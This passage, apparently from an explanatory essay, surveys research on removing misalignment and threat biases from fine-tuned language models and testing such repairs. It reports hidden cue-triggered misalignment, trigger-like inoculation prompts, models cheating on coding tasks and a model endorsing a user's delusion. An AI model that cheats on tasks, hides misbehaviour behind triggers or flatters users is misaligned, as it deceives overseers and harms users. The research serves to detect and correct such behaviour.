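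Reversing the labels doesn't return a model to where it started. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) misaligned and realigned Llama 3.1 over five rounds. The best realignment came from the same dataset that had caused the harm, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. Even so, with each round the misaligned model became less unsafe and the realigned model less safe, so the two gradually converged. General usefulness also fell modestly. A developer who swapped the hostile and benign readings in the original data might therefore remove most of the bias, but shouldn't assume that the second round of training would fully undo the first.

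*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested an indirect method, retraining abilities that harmful training had damaged. All the harmful datasets had made models worse at recognising their own text, and restoring that ability reduced misalignment in every case. Retraining a different ability didn't reduce misalignment in models trained on bad medical advice, which hadn't damaged that ability. Nobody knows which abilities a threat bias damages, so it is too early to try this method on a model that has one.

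### What remains behind a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tried three common remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. After each, they looked for conditional misalignment, which appears only with cues from the harmful training data.

In one test of dilution, GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 recipes. The fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were safe. When fish recipes made up 20% of the training data, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But it gave misaligned answers to questions that mentioned the sea, 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. The harm in these answers extended beyond recipes.

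A larger test mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the eight open-ended questions from the original insecure-code study.

| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | With the coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
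| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | GPT-4o | about 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

Including one conversation for every nine pieces of insecure code in the training data was enough to make GPT-4o appear aligned on ordinary questions. But cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data hardly lowered its rate of misaligned answers when the cue was present. On some questions, models trained on more insecure code gave fewer misaligned answers, so a test of only one or two questions could suggest the opposite trend.

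Dubiński and colleagues think a model can fit harmful examples in two ways, by changing its behaviour everywhere or only where a prompt resembles those examples. If the training data also contains good conversations, a change everywhere makes those conversations less likely and so raises the training loss. A change limited to similar prompts fits both kinds of data, so diluting the harmful examples with good ones teaches the model to misbehave only on those prompts.

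Training on good data afterwards worked far better. The 0.41% in the last row is about 10 answers out of 2,400, mostly to two of the eight questions. In the original study, a similar cue raised GPT-4o's rate from 20% to 65% without any remedy. The order of the data seems to matter more than the proportions. Insecure code made up 37.5% of the examples here (6,000 of 16,000), yet the rate under the cue was a small fraction of the 22.3% that came from a mixture with only 20% insecure code.

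The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, with a second source of good conversations, and in the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, where some misalignment under the cue remained after about 43,000 good examples. In GPT-4o, the remaining misalignment was very small. A threat bias that persisted at that level would do little extra harm, because ordinary models already give some needlessly negative readings and it would add only one more in every 250 prompts.

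Results may not always be this good. A model that learned a threat bias from incident reports might, even after retraining on friendly chats, still show it when handling such reports, where it does the most damage. A cue installed on purpose may also be harder to remove. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which deliberately trained triggers survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against adversarial prompts.

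### Inoculation prompting

A developer who still has the original model and the training data can also repeat the training with inoculation prompting, which limits what the model learns. The developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to every bad example, then leaves it out when people use the model. Suppose a model gives a hostile reading a probability of 2%. The training penalty for that answer is −ln 0.02, or 3.9, so the weights must change a lot. With the added instruction "Assume the worst about people", the probability might already be 90% and the penalty only 0.1, so the weights would change little.

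The instruction can then become a cue itself. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This inoculation prevented misalignment in ordinary use, but harmless system prompts, such as one describing the model as a truth-seeking AI, could bring it back at rates of up to 31%. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

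They also inoculated models against the Hitler persona. With the formatting cue, most of these models gave Hitler's name 1% of the time or less, down from 31%, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the inoculation prompt was restored. Some prompts with the opposite meaning also revived the persona. A request to be funny when role-playing did too, but this is weaker evidence because the same request raised the rate to 69% in models without inoculation. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases revived the persona, so the results depend heavily on wording.

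Inoculation prompting works better when the training data comes from the model itself. GPT-4.1 was trained to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. With the same prompt in place after training, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on written reasoning as well as answers lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1%.

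These differences may explain why Anthropic reported better results from inoculation. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it lowered emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. The tested models learned from their own answers and reasoned throughout, and the evaluations left out the inoculation prompt. In the same research, safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat tests but left up to 70% of it when the model worked as an agent.

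Newer versions have not solved the problem of cues. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark harmful data, and every cue tested that contained the word raised misalignment. Negating the instruction often failed to prevent this. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaced the prompt with an adapter and found substantially fewer surprising triggers. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes another repair that restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to answer as it would without the prompt.

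The instruction to pick the maladaptive option may have accidentally inoculated Milano and Marocco's models. If so, their sentence-completion tests understate how paranoid the models become when a prompt contains a similar instruction. Anyone trying to repair these models would first need to test them with that instruction.

### Correcting the model while it runs

Corrections at run time don't require the original weights or further training, but whoever runs the model must apply them to every answer. A calming prompt can lower an anxiety score, and steering away from the "toxic persona" suppressed misalignment in GPT-4o. However, constant steering also affects answers that were already fine.

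Activation capping avoids this by acting only when the activations leave their normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary answers. The resulting direction, the assistant axis, measures how closely a model is keeping to its usual role as a helpful assistant. At each chosen layer, capping changes the activations *h* to

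$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

where *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed along it. With τ at 5, an answer at position 7 stays as it is, because the minimum is zero. An answer at position 3 gives a minimum of −2, so the formula adds 2 along the axis and moves it up to 5.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. Without correction, such prompts had produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time in the three models. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in the two models for which they reported it, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. A model that started at 65% would still give harmful answers about a quarter of the time. The researchers used these same tests to pick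 the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

Capping may help frightened users even when nobody has altered the model. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users tended to move models away from the assistant end of the axis. In one test conversation, Qwen endorsed a user's growing delusion about a conscious AI. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen stayed measured and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. This is a single conversation, though, and the user's messages stayed the same whatever Qwen answered.

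The assistant axis probably would not correct an installed threat bias. Lu and colleagues tested models that were playing a role or drifting during a conversation, but none that had been fine-tuned to be biased. The characters nearest the assistant end include an analyst, an examiner and an evaluator. A model that calmly explains why the neighbour is probably keeping watch could sound like one of them, so its activations might never fall below the threshold. Capping how far the activations can move towards hostile interpretations would be more direct, but nobody appears to have tried it on a biased model.

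Thresholds and directions also may not work in other languages or models. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages. An operator might therefore fix the bias in English but leave it in Turkish, or distort Turkish answers that were fine. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) corrected small models with directions taken from those same models, but a direction from one family of models did not give targeted control over another.

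A correction may also remove information that the model needs. *SEDATE* (2026) suppressed neurons associated with aggression in six models. These neurons had been more active on aggressive texts than on harmless ones. After the correction, the difference was smaller in every model and almost vanished in the two Mistral models, which also had the largest safety improvements in their categories. Other neurons might still carry the distinction, but if they don't, the correction would reduce the threat bias by leaving the model unable to tell an abusive message from a friendly one.

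### The closest later evidence

Recent work on negative beliefs shows how an installed disposition can resist partial removal. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each training set expressed one of six beliefs about the self, such as being incapable or unlovable. About 340 reactions were enough to shift a model's choices towards the same belief on questions about memory, coping and the causes of events. When the role changed to a standard assistant prompt or no prompt, the shift kept 44% to 88% of its size.

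These beliefs resemble the depression that Milano and Marocco induced, though none is a threat bias. Models trained to see themselves as unlovable expected somewhat worse treatment from other people, but the effect was only slightly larger than in models trained on the other negative beliefs.

Wu and colleagues kept each belief in its own adapter on a frozen model, so unloading the adapter removes it. They also tried to remove only the part of the adapter specific to one belief. Before the removal, Llama-3.1-8B chose the trained belief over others of the same sign (negative or positive) 51.1% of the time, where chance would give 33.3%. Afterward it still did so 44.8% of the time, so about two thirds of the excess remained. This figure measures how specific the belief is, so a general gloominess could persist even if it fell to 33.3%. Nadaf similarly found that three different edits to the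 weights failed to remove emergent misalignment.

When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the training reactions with ones from a different belief, the target belief became less specific than when they used neutral replacements. They did this during the original training, so the experiment didn't test repair. But together with OpenAI's result on secure code, it suggests that retraining on sensible readings of ambiguous events would correct a threat bias better than retraining on polite conversation about other subjects.

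### How to test a repair

The usual misalignment questions are a poor test of whether a threat bias is gone. Wu and colleagues' models gave misaligned answers to these questions at most 0.1% of the time even with the negative beliefs fully in place, so a low rate after treatment would not show that the treatment had worked. A proper test has to measure directly whether the model interprets matched harmless, ambiguous and hostile scenes as hostile, and compare the repaired model with the original if one exists.

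Testers should present the scenes both as ordinary messages and with the cues from the biased training. For Milano and Marocco's models, those cues are numbered options and the instruction to pick the maladaptive one. Testers should also give the original model the same prompts, because it may follow the instruction too. Detecting a weak remaining bias takes many answers. If the true failure rate is 0.41%, a tester who collects 100 independent answers with the cues has a 66% chance of seeing no failures, and needs about 730 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

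A tester who doesn't know the training data has to guess the cues, but developers who know it may be able to use a finding from *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026). Prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produced activations closer to those of the inoculation context, and this similarity was a better predictor than the prompts' wording. A developer could rank thousands of candidate prompts by similarity and test the closest ones, including some that a human reader would think unrelated to the inoculation context.

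Testers should run each test with reasoning on and off, since reasoning can hide a change that is obvious without it. Activation readings can add evidence, but testers should not rely on the direction that the repair suppressed. If a correction caps activations along a hostility direction, the reading along that direction will fall whether or not the model has stopped misjudging people. A better check is to take a separate measurement and compare it with the same measurement on the original model after the same good training, because harmless training can move these readings too.

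Further fine-tuning can show whether the repair removed the bias or only suppressed it. A tester can fine-tune the repaired model on harmless data about another subject, as a later customer might, and check whether hostile readings return. The tester can also use a small amount of the biased data. The return of the bias proves little in this second test, because the original model, which never had the bias, would eventually learn it too, so the tester should compare how fast the two models learn it. If the original needs 400 biased examples before it gives hostile readings to half of the ambiguous scenes, and the repaired model needs only 50, the repair has left most of the bias easy to restore.

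Finally, the repaired model must still recognise real threats. Repairs can damage other abilities, as *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) found when it tested ways to stop models misbehaving after users repeatedly rejected their work. Only two of the interventions reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection caused, and both damaged error correction.

Measuring both hits and false alarms shows whether repairing a threat bias has damaged the model. In the earlier invented example, the original model recognised 85% of hostile scenes and wrongly called 18% of benign ones hostile. Suppose a repaired model calls only 5% of benign scenes hostile but recognises just 55% of hostile ones. Its sensitivity, 1.77, is close to the original's 1.95, but its criterion has moved from −0.06 to 0.76, which means it is much more inclined to judge scenes harmless. A developer who counted only false alarms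 would think the repaired model was better than the original, although it now misses almost half of the hostile scenes.
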